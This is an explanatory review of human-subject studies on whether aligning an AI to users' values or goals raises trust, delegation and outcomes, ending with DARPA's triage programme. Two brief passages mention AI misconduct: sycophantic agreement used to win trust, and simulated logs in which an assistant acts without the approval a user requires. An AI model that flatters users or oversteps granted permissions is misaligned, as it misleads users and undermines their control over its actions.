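# How much evidence human-subject studies provide about the benefits of aligning AI to its users

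## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Alignment to users means making an AI's decisions or advice reflect the values, goals or views of the person using it. It is one branch of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems follow human instructions, intentions and values. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, give an example of misalignment with a user. A digital assistant answers an academic's mail, and a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant has the academic's past refusals of such requests to go on, but not the values behind them, so it sends a polite refusal when the academic would have said yes.

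Many researchers expect alignment to users to prevent such mistakes and also to help people trust the AI more and fare better with it. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, describe value similarity, the degree to which a person's values and the AI's match, as a promising route to the right amount of trust. The *In the Moment* programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, investigates whether aligning an AI to individual people affects their willingness to hand it decisions in fields such as medicine. According to *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), which reports a robot experiment, earlier work simply assumed the benefit.

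### From an aligned AI to a better outcome

The expectation runs through several steps:

alignment to the user → perceived value similarity → trust → reliance or delegation → better outcomes

Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that the AI will serve them well when they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person follows the AI's advice or overrides it. Delegation is handing the decision over to the AI entirely. The outcome is what happens to the user or the task, such as the user's well-being or the accuracy of a diagnosis, not what the user thinks of the AI.

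Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. Users cannot inspect an AI's objectives, so they judge its values from its behaviour. They may miss a real match or perceive one that does not exist. Hegemann and colleagues found no validated questionnaire for measuring this perception and built their own. They distinguish it from trust, since a person can trust a system to do a task well even if it pursues goals the person would reject.

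How much people trust an AI also doesn't always match how much they rely on it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how warm a conversational AI was and how closely it fitted its answers to the user's context. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people took its advice. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. People also seem less willing to let an AI act for them than to consult it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers, each of which matched the participant's own measured values in its decisions, its reasons or both. Participants turned down all three in 12% of choices when they imagined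 consulting one on a new task, and in 38% when they imagined letting one act on their behalf.

The last step, from reliance to outcome, depends on which advice people follow. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. They warn that people may place high trust in a system that aligns with them and not properly assess its advice.

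Proving every step of the claim separately would not prove the whole claim. Medical researchers have seen this problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements used in place of slower outcomes such as death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a disturbance of the heartbeat. The drug reduced arrhythmias, and arrhythmias were associated with cardiac death, but follow-up trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* offers one explanation for such failures, which is that a treatment can affect survival directly as well as through the surrogate.

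Alignment could have such a side effect, because an AI that wins trust by thinking like its user may also repeat the user's mistakes. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model this mathematically in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* In their model, "aligned" means agreeing with the user's judgment, not sharing the user's values. Users follow their own judgment when they feel confident, and when they feel unsure they follow the AI with probability r = 1 − q, where q is the share of confident cases in which the AI contradicted them.

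Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user errs in 40% of the cases where they are unsure. One AI errs in only 20% of those cases, but it contradicts the user in 30% of the cases where they are confident, so the user follows its advice in only 70% of the unsure ones. The user's error rate in unsure cases is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%. A second AI never contradicts the confident user, who therefore always follows its advice when unsure, but it errs in 35% of those cases, and so does the user. The user trusts the second AI more and makes more errors with it. This model of behaviour can't replace an experiment, but it shows one way that trust and outcomes could move in opposite directions.

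### Where the expectation comes from

The idea that similar values produce trust comes from research on how people judge risks they cannot assess for themselves. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. They hypothesized that people trust those who hold similar salient values, meaning the values that matter to the person in that situation, and that this trust makes a technology look more beneficial and less risky. The answers fitted this model very well. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, then separated trust, which is based on value similarity, from confidence, which is based on past performance, though either can lead people to cooperate.

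Surveys of this kind can show that value similarity and trust are correlated, but not which causes the other, because people may well assume that an institution they already trust shares their values. In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) ran an experiment in which 152 students estimated the annual risk of death from activities such as scuba diving or mining, with advice from two human advisers. One adviser's figures differed from the true risk by about 5%, the other's by about 20%. Before starting, the students agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". Each student then read a short text in which one adviser had given the same five answers as the student and the other had given the opposite five.

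Students said they trusted an adviser more, and gave the advice more weight, when the adviser was more accurate or shared their values, and neither effect depended on the other. For half the students, the like-minded adviser was the less accurate one. These students gave relatively less weight to the better advice, which on average makes estimates worse. So the best early experiment supports the claim that similar values increase reliance, but it also gives reason to doubt that this reliance improves outcomes.

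Researchers extended the claim to machines by analogy. Verberne, Ham and Midden reasoned that because people tend to treat smart systems like humans, and similarity raises trust in humans, it should also raise trust in a virtual agent. They tested this in a driving simulator. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018), in *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, ran studies of 165 and 139 people, who were asked to imagine medical situations. Sharing a view of how to treat the illness raised trust in both an AI and a human, though participants trusted the AI less overall. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, explicitly adopted the hypothesis from Siegrist's work. They suggest that someone who values cost-efficiency over beauty in a building will probably trust an architect who does the same, and they expected people to judge AI agents the same way.

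The analogy is reasonable, and some evidence for it concerns similarities other than values. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), reports that perceived similarity, for instance in behaviour or demographic traits, increases the use of advice from both human and AI advisers. But in the original theory, similar values are a clue to an adviser's motives, and it is less clear what they reveal about a machine when its developer can adjust its stated values to each customer.

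### The difference a study has to estimate

If the claim is that alignment benefits users, the quantity of interest is the difference between a user's outcome with an aligned AI and the same user's outcome with a non-aligned AI of equal accuracy. Averaged over users:

effect of alignment = average of [outcome with aligned AI − outcome with non-aligned AI]

The AIs being compared must be equally accurate because a better-informed AI would help people whatever its values. On moral questions, which have no answer key, they can be matched only on the accuracy of the factual part of their advice, such as how likely a consequence is. Comparing an aligned AI with no AI would mix the effect of alignment with the effect of having help.

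A hypothetical example shows why trust cannot substitute for this difference. A hundred users each face one yes-or-no decision. Whichever version of the AI they use, its advice is right for 70 of them and wrong for 30.

| | Non-aligned AI | Aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Users who follow right advice | 50 | 60 |
| Users who follow wrong advice | 10 | 20 |
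| Users who override right advice | 20 | 10 |
| Users who override wrong advice | 20 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

Users trust the aligned AI more, and 80 follow its advice, compared with 60 for the non-aligned AI. But the number of correct decisions stays at 70. Of the 40 users who override the non-aligned AI, half are right to do so. Twenty of those 40 follow the aligned AI, 10 of them after right advice and 10 after wrong advice. If the split had been 5 and 15, correct decisions would have fallen to 60, with the same rise in reliance. A study that measured only trust, or only how often people followed the AI, would have produced the same results in both cases.

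### Designs and numbers

The same person can't make the same decision for the first time with both AIs, so the standard solution is to assign each person to one version at random. On average, the groups then match on everything else, including traits that nobody measured. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that in clinical trials this lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment alone.

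In a between-subjects study, each participant encounters only one version of the AI. In the driving simulator of Verberne and colleagues, for example, the agent was either similar to the participant or not. In a within-subjects study, such as the one by Park and colleagues, each participant encounters every version. Within-subjects studies need fewer people because each participant serves as their own comparison. But seeing the versions side by side, which most users outside a laboratory never do, makes the difference easy to notice, and experience with one version can affect the response to the next.

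Any estimate from a sample is uncertain. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 users to each AI and 70 in each group decide correctly. The estimated difference is zero, but the interval runs from about −13 to +13 percentage points, so a gain or loss of ten points remains possible. Having more participants increases a study's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists.

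Three measures of effect size recur in this literature:

- The standardised difference, d, divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the rise from 4.0 to 5.2 gives d = 0.8, and the average user of the aligned AI trusts it more than about 79% of the other users trust theirs.
- A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and tells how closely two measurements move together. Twyman and colleagues cite two questionnaire studies with correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 between value similarity and trust, and found only 0.25 and 0.30 in their own experiment. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two measurements have in common, about 44% for 0.66 and 6% for 0.25.
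- An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. In the invented example the odds of following the AI are 80 to 20 with the aligned version and 60 to 40 with the other, or 4 against 1.5, an odds ratio of 2.7. That sounds larger than it is, since only a third more users follow the advice. For correct decisions the odds ratio is 1, which means no difference.

### Why alignment alone need not bring a benefit

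Theory also gives a reason to distinguish alignment from benefit. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a rational person should hand a decision to an AI. Their answer depends on the AI's values, its accuracy, and its "reach", meaning the actions and opportunities open to it. People already reason this way about other people. For example, investors use advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than what they lose to the conflict of interest.

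One of their examples shows how values and accuracy trade off. Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. Alone, she always opens it and averages 2.00. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain, but his payoff from opening it is Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3, with equal chances, so by her standards he is sometimes too eager to open it and sometimes too cautious. If Alice delegates to him, she averages 1.92, slightly less than on her own. If Bob had the same information but exactly her payoffs, she would average 2.33. If he shared her payoffs but had no extra information, he would always open the box, as she does, and she would average 2.00, so perfect alignment would bring her no gain over deciding alone.

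In a second example, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225. On her own, Alice never opens it and gets $0. Bob again learns one value that the box does not hold, but he values each sum by its square root, which changes how he balances gains against losses. Delegating to him still earns Alice $22.92 on average, compared with $29.17 if Bob shares her attitude to money. These figures leave out the $50 fee that Herrmann and colleagues have Alice pay Bob, which would wipe out the gain. Both Bobs are equally accurate, so the $6.25 difference is the effect of alignment. Most of Alice's gain comes from information that both Bobs have.

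Reach can matter even when beliefs and values are identical. In a third example, Alice can access three boxes, and Bob can access the same three plus two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, the average payoff is 0.67 for Alice and 1.90 for Bob. Wider reach can also do harm if it brings an AI into situations with worse options.

If an AI has sound beliefs and makes the decision itself, sharing the user's values cannot lower the user's expected payoff compared with a non-aligned AI that has the same information and options. This guarantee does not cover advice, where the user makes the final decision and may accept more of the AI's errors because they trust it more. It also assumes that people and machines weigh evidence and payoffs perfectly. It therefore describes when delegation would be rational, and experiments are needed to find out what people actually do.

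Herrmann and colleagues prove that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, while delegating in one context can be worthwhile even when values differ considerably. So participants' willingness to delegate a particular task in a study, with its particular stakes and options, is no evidence that they would be wise to delegate elsewhere.

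## Checking what was aligned: values, goals or agreement

Researchers use the word "alignment" for different experimental changes. In one study, the aligned AI promotes values that the participant holds. In another, it follows a scoring rule the experimenter set, whether or not the participant cares about the rule. A reader can find out what a study tested by looking up how the aligned version differed from the other and describing that difference without the word "alignment". It also helps to check whether participants noticed the difference, because in one of the best-known studies they largely did not.

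### Designed and perceived similarity

Mehrotra and colleagues recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and kept the 89 who passed an attention check. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire that scores ten basic values, such as security, self-direction and achievement. The researchers then ranked each person's values and built five agents based on the ranking. The first agent promoted the person's two highest values, the second promoted the next two, and so on down to the lowest two.

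Participants then imagined having to rescue a hostage from a building. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added advice that expressed its two values. The agent for security and self-direction, for example, told participants to hand the kidnapper to the police but left the choice of equipment to them. Each participant met all five agents in random order and, after each one, rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

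Participants rated the second and third agents as more similar to themselves than the first, although the design was meant to make the first agent the most similar and the fifth the least. The researchers therefore set the five categories aside and correlated the similarity ratings with the trust ratings. Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rank order, was 0.46, which means that for two ratings picked at random, the agent with the higher similarity score also has the higher trust score about 73% of the time, ignoring ties. In a regression, perceived similarity accounted for 31% of the variation in trust.

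So the reported association is between trust and perceived similarity, not the similarity that the researchers designed. They controlled which values each agent promoted, but not how similar participants felt to it. As in the early surveys on risk, perceived similarity could be raising trust, trust could be raising perceived similarity, or something else could be raising both. The analysis also pooled 436 ratings from 89 people. Someone who gives high ratings on every questionnaire contributes up to five data points with high similarity and high trust, which strengthens the correlation even if the agents had no effect.

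More than 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had ranked highest on similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned common values and 23% mentioned balanced advice. These answers suggest that values mattered to some people, but participants chose after rating all five agents, so their choices may reflect whatever had already made them like one agent.

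Mehrotra and colleagues offer two explanations for the failed design. Someone who ranks self-direction first on a general questionnaire may care more about security in a hostage rescue. Participants may also have read different values into the advice than the researchers had written into it. Both would be problems for a developer aligning a product to its users, because the agent that best matched participants' questionnaire answers in this study was not the one that seemed most like them.

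The study shows that people who think an agent shares their values also tend to say that they trust it. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites it for a stronger claim, that value similarity between user and agent positively affects trust.

Li and Xu (2025), in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, ran one experiment with this limitation and a second without it. In Experiment 1, 145 people read statements on social issues from two advisers, one conservative and one open to change. About half believed both advisers were AI systems, and the rest believed both were human. Participants picked the adviser whose views were closer to their own. They then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources, rated their willingness to consult each adviser and chose whose advice to adopt.

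People preferred the like-minded AI, with d = 0.79 for consulting it and d = 0.85 for adopting its advice. The figures for human advisers were 0.79 and 0.92, and the differences between AI and human advisers were not statistically significant. Each d is the average preference divided by the spread of preferences among participants, so it is not comparable with a d from a between-subjects study, which compares two groups of people. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.79 means about 79% of participants leaned towards the like-minded adviser.

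In Experiment 2, Li and Xu decided which adviser would be similar to the participant. The 116 participants filled in a values questionnaire and then saw two radar charts, each comparing their own value profile with an adviser's. The profiles nearly matched on one chart and diverged on the other. The preference for the matching AI was now d = 0.92 for consulting it and d = 1.63 for adopting its advice. On questions of value, but not of fact, the preference for the matching adviser was weaker with AI advisers than with human ones.

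This experiment does test value similarity, because participants could not choose which adviser counted as similar. But only the chart distinguished the two imaginary advisers, and people who must choose between unfamiliar advisers will use whatever information they have. The experiment doesn't show how much values would matter to users who also knew how often each AI was right.

### Shared goals

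Goals are narrower than values and easier to match, since a researcher can ask people what they want from a particular task. In *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, Verberne, Ham and Midden asked 61 people to rank comfort, energy efficiency and speed as driving goals. Participants then read descriptions of three adaptive cruise control systems, which regulate a car's speed. All three systems followed the participant's own ranking in one group and the reverse ranking in the other.

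Participants who read about systems that shared their goals rated them 4.40 for trustworthiness on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.95 in the other group, a d of about 0.5. The difference was significant at p < 0.05 on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives a p of about 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0 to 1. There was a larger difference between a system that only told the driver when to brake or accelerate, which participants rated 4.78, and one that took over without explanation, which they rated 3.65.

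*Trusting a virtual driver that looks, acts, and thinks like you* (2015), the same team's simulator study mentioned in the previous section, reports that 111 participants trusted a similar virtual driver more than a dissimilar one, both before and after riding with it. However, the researchers varied the driver's face, head movements and driving goals together, according to *A virtual twin* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. The face alone could therefore explain the difference in trust, so the study cannot show that shared goals contributed.

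A triage experiment at Arizona State University produced the most lopsided result in this literature. In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) asked 132 people to imagine being a primary care physician who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient was worth points for profit, for the relationship with the clinic and for the severity of the illness. Lee told participants to collect as many points as possible and to end with at least 10 more relationship points than profit points. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for every point they fell short of that margin.

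After making their own selection, participants saw the point totals of a collaborator's selection and could keep their own or switch to the collaborator's. Lee randomly assigned each participant a human or automated collaborator that was either "goal-aligned" or "goal-misaligned". Of the 66 participants with an aligned collaborator, 39 switched, including 15 whose collaborator was automated. None of the 66 with a misaligned collaborator switched.

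The difference between the collaborators' plans explains this result. The aligned collaborator's plan had the best possible total that met the 10-point target, while the misaligned one's missed the target and brought a penalty. Nearly all participants had met the target themselves, so switching to the misaligned collaborator would have meant taking a penalty they had avoided. Participants who cared only about their score, not the collaborator's goals, would also have refused to switch.

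The aligned collaborator also matched the experimenter's goals rather than the participant's. In interviews, 42 of the 132 participants described goals of their own, and 38 of these put the sickest patients first, so for them the "aligned" collaborator had the wrong priorities. Lee acknowledges this and suggests that future studies adapt the collaborator to each person's actual goals. The experiment shows that people reject advice that visibly breaks the rules of their task, which is much less surprising than its headline figure suggests.

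### Agreement with a verdict

Other researchers let the AI reach a verdict and check whether it is the one the participant favours. Yokoi and Nakayachi did this with moral dilemmas. Participants first said what they would want in an unavoidable accident, and then read that a self-driving car had made the same choice or the opposite one. Saving the larger number counted as utilitarian, and refusing to harm someone by a deliberate act counted as deontological. Yokoi, in *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討*, a doctoral summary on what determines trust in self-driving cars, brings together six experiments of this kind:

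| Participants | Choice | Did a matching verdict raise trust? |
|---|---|---|
| 128 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit one | Yes, when both were utilitarian |
| 71 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit a woman and a baby | No evidence when both were deontological |
| 196 students | The same | No evidence when both were deontological |
| 270 students | Hit two people, or swerve and hit one | Yes |
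| 605 graduates | Medical AI: treat one patient already in hospital, or two who arrive later | Yes |
| 609 graduates | Repeat of the woman-and-baby experiments | Yes |

After the first three experiments, *Trust in Autonomous Cars* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2020) concluded that the effect of shared values on trust depends on which value the car shares with the person. The large repeat then found an effect for both kinds of verdict, so the two earlier failures to find one may have come from small samples. The medical experiment in *The Effect of Value Similarity on Trust in the Automation Systems* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021) extended the result beyond cars and students.

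These experiments test agreement well, but it is less certain that they test values, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who would let the car hit five people to spare a woman and a baby may object to deliberate harm, as the label "deontological" implies, or may think that babies should be saved first. The car's choice matches both people's, although they hold different values and would disagree about the next dilemma. According to the summary, developers face a related difficulty. About 80% of participants preferred the utilitarian choice in the first experiment, while between 60% and 80% preferred the deontological one in the next two, so a person's answer to one dilemma does not show what they would want in another.

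*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) is further from a test of value alignment. Its AI was a statistical program that detects unusual patterns in decisions, and nothing in the descriptions suggested that it had values. In some scenarios its finding suited liberal participants, such as that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In others it suited conservatives, such as that a judge ruled unusually often for environmental claims against corporations. Across three preregistered experiments, 804 people said whether the accused person should be investigated (in the third experiment, suspended) and whether they trusted the AI's judgement.

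Participants were more willing to act when the finding suited their politics. In the first experiment, for each standard deviation by which a participant was more conservative, willingness to act on a conservative finding rose by 0.31 standard deviations relative to a liberal one. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 0.15 to 0.47. The figure for trust was only 0.13, with an interval that included zero. In the second experiment, the trust figure was 0.20, with an interval that narrowly excluded zero. In the third, which measured attitudes to each issue directly, the trust figures were 0.12 for LGBTQ+ rights and 0.04 for the environment. A favourable attitude to AI in general predicted trust more strongly in that experiment, at 0.26 for LGBTQ+ rights and 0.23 for the environment.

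The larger effect is on whether participants wanted the loan manager investigated, which may have little to do with AI. Supporters of gay rights would probably want an investigation no matter who had found the pattern, and Liu and Moore did not include a version in which a human auditor reported it. Trust in the AI is more relevant here, but the results on trust were weak and inconsistent.

### Whose wishes the AI follows

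An AI can also align with someone other than its user. Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, ran four randomised experiments that varied how far an AI's creator could steer it, how far its user could, and how autonomously it acted. People's trust in the creator carried over to the AI more strongly when the creator could steer the AI, and less strongly when the user could or when the AI was more autonomous.

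This is not evidence about how much people trust an AI that follows its user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of trust in a company adds 0.6 points of trust in an AI that the company steers, but only 0.3 points in an AI that the user steers. People who distrust the company may then prefer the user-steered AI, while people who admire it may prefer the company-steered one, so people could trust either AI more on average.

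Participants who read that an AI shares their values may still wonder whether it will keep doing so if its developer's interests change. The other studies leave this question out, and none of the experiments on matched values, goals or verdicts told participants who controlled the AI.

### Other explanations for higher trust

Even where the aligned AI earned higher ratings, people may have been treating agreement as a sign of competence rather than responding to shared values. Someone who thinks their opinion is probably correct can sensibly conclude that an adviser who expresses the same opinion is probably correct too, and so trust it more, without considering the adviser's values.

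A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a participant believes that half of all AI advisers are good and answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the other half are poor and answer 60% correctly. The participant answers 70% correctly, and everyone's errors are independent. A good adviser then agrees with the participant on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of questions, and a poor one on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. After five agreements in a row, the probability that the adviser is good has risen from 50% to

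0.66⁵ / (0.66⁵ + 0.54⁵) ≈ 73%.

After five disagreements, it has fallen to about 18%. A researcher who called the agreeing adviser "aligned" would find a large effect of alignment on trust, even though the participants were judging accuracy.

Experiments differ in how well they rule this out. The first cruise control experiment by Verberne and colleagues included safety among the goals, so participants might have distrusted the mismatched system because it seemed unsafe. The researchers therefore left safety out of their experiment with 61 people. In that experiment, a system that put speed first could be aligned for one participant and misaligned for another, so neither group should have read about better systems overall, provided that people's rankings varied. Twyman and colleagues varied accuracy and shared values separately in their experiment with human advisers.

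*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) sets out another approach, in which participants review four simulated week-long logs of an AI that handles jobs such as grocery shopping and study scheduling. In one log, the AI acts or asks for approval just as the user has requested. In the others, it keeps making suggestions after the user has delegated the job, acts without the approval the user requires, or mixes good and bad interventions. Every task ends correctly in all four logs, but this doesn't fully equalise how competent the AI seems, because an assistant that keeps asking after being told to go ahead may look unable to follow instructions.

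Moral dilemmas only partly avoid the problem. They have no agreed correct answer, but a participant who thinks saving five people is obviously right may regard a car that does otherwise as badly programmed. In Liu and Moore's scenarios and in Lee's triage task, participants had even more reason to judge the AI by whether it seemed right.

A general good impression can also produce the association, because people who find an AI pleasant or impressive may rate it higher on everything, including value similarity and trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that users perceived a chatbot as more similar to themselves when it was made warmer or more competent, and that greater competence also raised their trust. Perceived similarity and trust can therefore rise together without any change to the AI's values.

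This matters most for the hostage study, whose regression corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between perceived similarity and trust. If a general impression correlated 0.75 with each of the two ratings, it would produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 even if similarity had no effect on trust. The data don't rule this out. Most of the other experiments avoided the problem by assigning the aligned or non-aligned version at random and comparing trust between the assigned versions. In the virtual driver study, this comparison supports an effect of overall resemblance. The study also found that perceived similarity accounted for the effect, but that finding relies on participants' own ratings and so has the same weakness as the hostage study.

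Finally, participants may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. The expected answer was easy to guess in Li and Xu's second experiment, where people filled in a questionnaire about their values, saw one chart that fit them and one that did not, and then said whose advice they would prefer. The hostage study likewise asked about value similarity and trust after each of five agents. Between-subjects designs make the hypothesis harder to guess, but participants in the cruise control study, which used one, still saw their own ranking of goals next to the system's.

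Liu and Moore's first two experiments allow a rough check on whether participants inflated the effects by guessing the study's purpose. Participants in the first judged several scenarios, while those in the second saw only one and had less chance to work out the purpose. The political effect on willingness to act fell from 0.31 to 0.19, as one would expect if guessing had inflated it, but the effect on trust rose from 0.13 to 0.20. The intervals are too wide for either change to mean much. For the third experiment, Liu and Moore added questions about wealthy people and social media to distract participants from the issues under study.

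### Whether the different manipulations confirm each other

Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that, although each study has faults, it would be odd for so many different methods to be wrong in the same direction. Researchers have matched AI to people's values, goals, verdicts and faces, in both transport and medicine, and people usually preferred the AI that matched them. Yokoi makes a similar argument, noting that the effect held across different participants and in both fields.

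The reply works if the studies' weaknesses are unrelated, since unrelated errors would tend to cancel out. Here, many of the weaknesses are the same, and they push in the same direction:

| Study | What the aligned AI shared with the participant | Rules out perceived competence? | Rules out a general impression? | Rules out guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Values, as the participant perceived them | Partly | No | No |
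| Li and Xu, Experiment 2 | A profile of values on a chart | Partly | Yes | No |
| Verberne and colleagues, cruise control | A ranking of driving goals | Largely | Yes | Partly |
| Verberne and colleagues, virtual driver | Face, head movements and goals | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Yokoi and Nakayachi, self-driving cars | A verdict on one dilemma | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Liu and Moore | A finding that suited their politics | No | Yes | Partly |
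| Lee | The scoring rules of the task | No | Yes | Partly |

A "yes" for general impression means that the researchers, rather than the participants, decided which version counted as aligned. The cruise control experiment comes out best, but it had 61 participants and its result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test. The largest effects come from the chart experiment, where guessing was easiest, and the triage experiment, where the misaligned advice brought a penalty.

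The results are also more mixed than the reply suggests. Two of the six experiments in Yokoi's summary found no evidence of an effect. Liu and Moore ran four tests of trust, counting the two issues in their last experiment separately, and two of those also found no evidence of an effect. In Lee's study, 27 of the 66 participants kept their own plan even with an aligned collaborator.

Where the results agree, they support a broader idea than value alignment, namely that people like systems that resemble them. Psychologists have long known that people are attracted to others with similar attitudes, values or personalities. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* describes research that extends this to machines, including early evidence that users prefer computers with a personality like their own. In an online restaurant ranking experiment, dominant people gave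 higher ratings to a dominant system and submissive people to a submissive one, although the match did not make the system more persuasive. If people also respond well to a matching face or manner, the variety of successful manipulations is evidence that resemblance in general is attractive, but it does not show that people trust an AI because they expect it to act on their values. A developer could exploit resemblance through sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) without making the AI serve its users any better.

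Li and Xu's second experiment helps test whether people use an adviser's values to predict what it will recommend or simply favour advisers who seem like them. If they use values to predict recommendations, shared values should matter more on questions of value than on questions of fact. Averaged over human and AI advisers, the preference for the like-minded adviser did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. The preference was weaker for AI than for human advisers only on questions of value. Participants may have taken shared values as a sign of good intentions, which are also useful in someone who reports facts, but the same pattern would appear if they simply favoured whichever adviser seemed more like them.

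## Testing whether people delegate to an AI that decides as they do

Most experiments described so far told participants what an AI valued or showed them a single verdict. DARPA's In the Moment programme comes closer to how people might use an aligned AI at work. Its researchers measure how a medic makes difficult decisions, set up an AI to decide the same way, and ask whether the medic would delegate such decisions to it.

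### Why the programme chose triage

In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), programme manager Matt Turek defined difficult decisions as those where trusted decision-makers disagree, no answer is right, and there is uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values. Battlefield triage, deciding which of the wounded to treat first, fits this definition. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medic who treats several moderately injured patients because more people will survive. Another medic might use the same supplies on the one patient closest to death.

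Developers normally test an AI against answers that people agree on, but here there are none. The programme borrowed an alternative from medical imaging, where radiologists can disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Researchers in that field count software as comparable to a human if its outline of the organ falls within the range of outlines that experts draw.

Triage also suits the question about alignment because it can be studied using decisions with no right answer. When one AI is plainly more accurate than another, people can prefer it whether or not it decides as they do. Having no right answer removes much of this problem, although a medic may still believe that their own choice was correct and treat an AI's agreement as a sign of competence.

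*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust, for the programme's purposes, as willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The AI would then act without a human supervisor who could override a bad decision.

### From a medic's choices to an alignment score

Participants first work through short scenarios, each of which forces a trade-off. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used the answers to assess military medical personnel on four attributes:

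- Merit focus is how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, for instance by treating the victim of an attack before the attacker.
- Affiliation focus is how far they favour patients with ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far they put their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far they go looking for more casualties instead of treating the ones they have.

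The researchers then need a number for how closely an AI's decisions resemble the medic's. In their experiments for the programme, Cohn and colleagues describe each attribute by the spread of a person's choices over many scenarios, because a medic who usually tries to save the most people will not do so every time. They compare the medic's spread with the AI's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In a simplified form, where p and q are the shares of each kind of choice made by the medic and the AI, it is

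JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2.

The divergence is 0 if the two choose in identical proportions and 1 if they never make the same kind of choice, so a lower number means closer alignment. In an invented example, a medic takes the option that saves the most lives in 80% of cases. An AI that takes it in 70% of cases has a divergence of 0.01 from the medic, and one that takes it in 20% has a divergence of 0.28.

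*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how Kitware, a software company, built AIs that can match different people. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the option whose ratings are closest to a target profile. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier version, which used written instructions and repeated sampling. These raised the share of choices that fitted the target from about 50% to about 85% in the best model. The programme's baseline AI is given no information about the attributes.

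For each participant, McVay and colleagues selected the most and the least closely aligned target. Participants then saw decisions by an aligned, a baseline and a misaligned AI and rated their trust in each. They also had to say whether they would delegate to the aligned or the baseline AI. This improves on the hostage study, where participants' own ratings were the only measure of similarity. McVay and colleagues controlled what the AIs did and confirmed that the aligned AI matched its targets better than the baseline AI on all four attributes.

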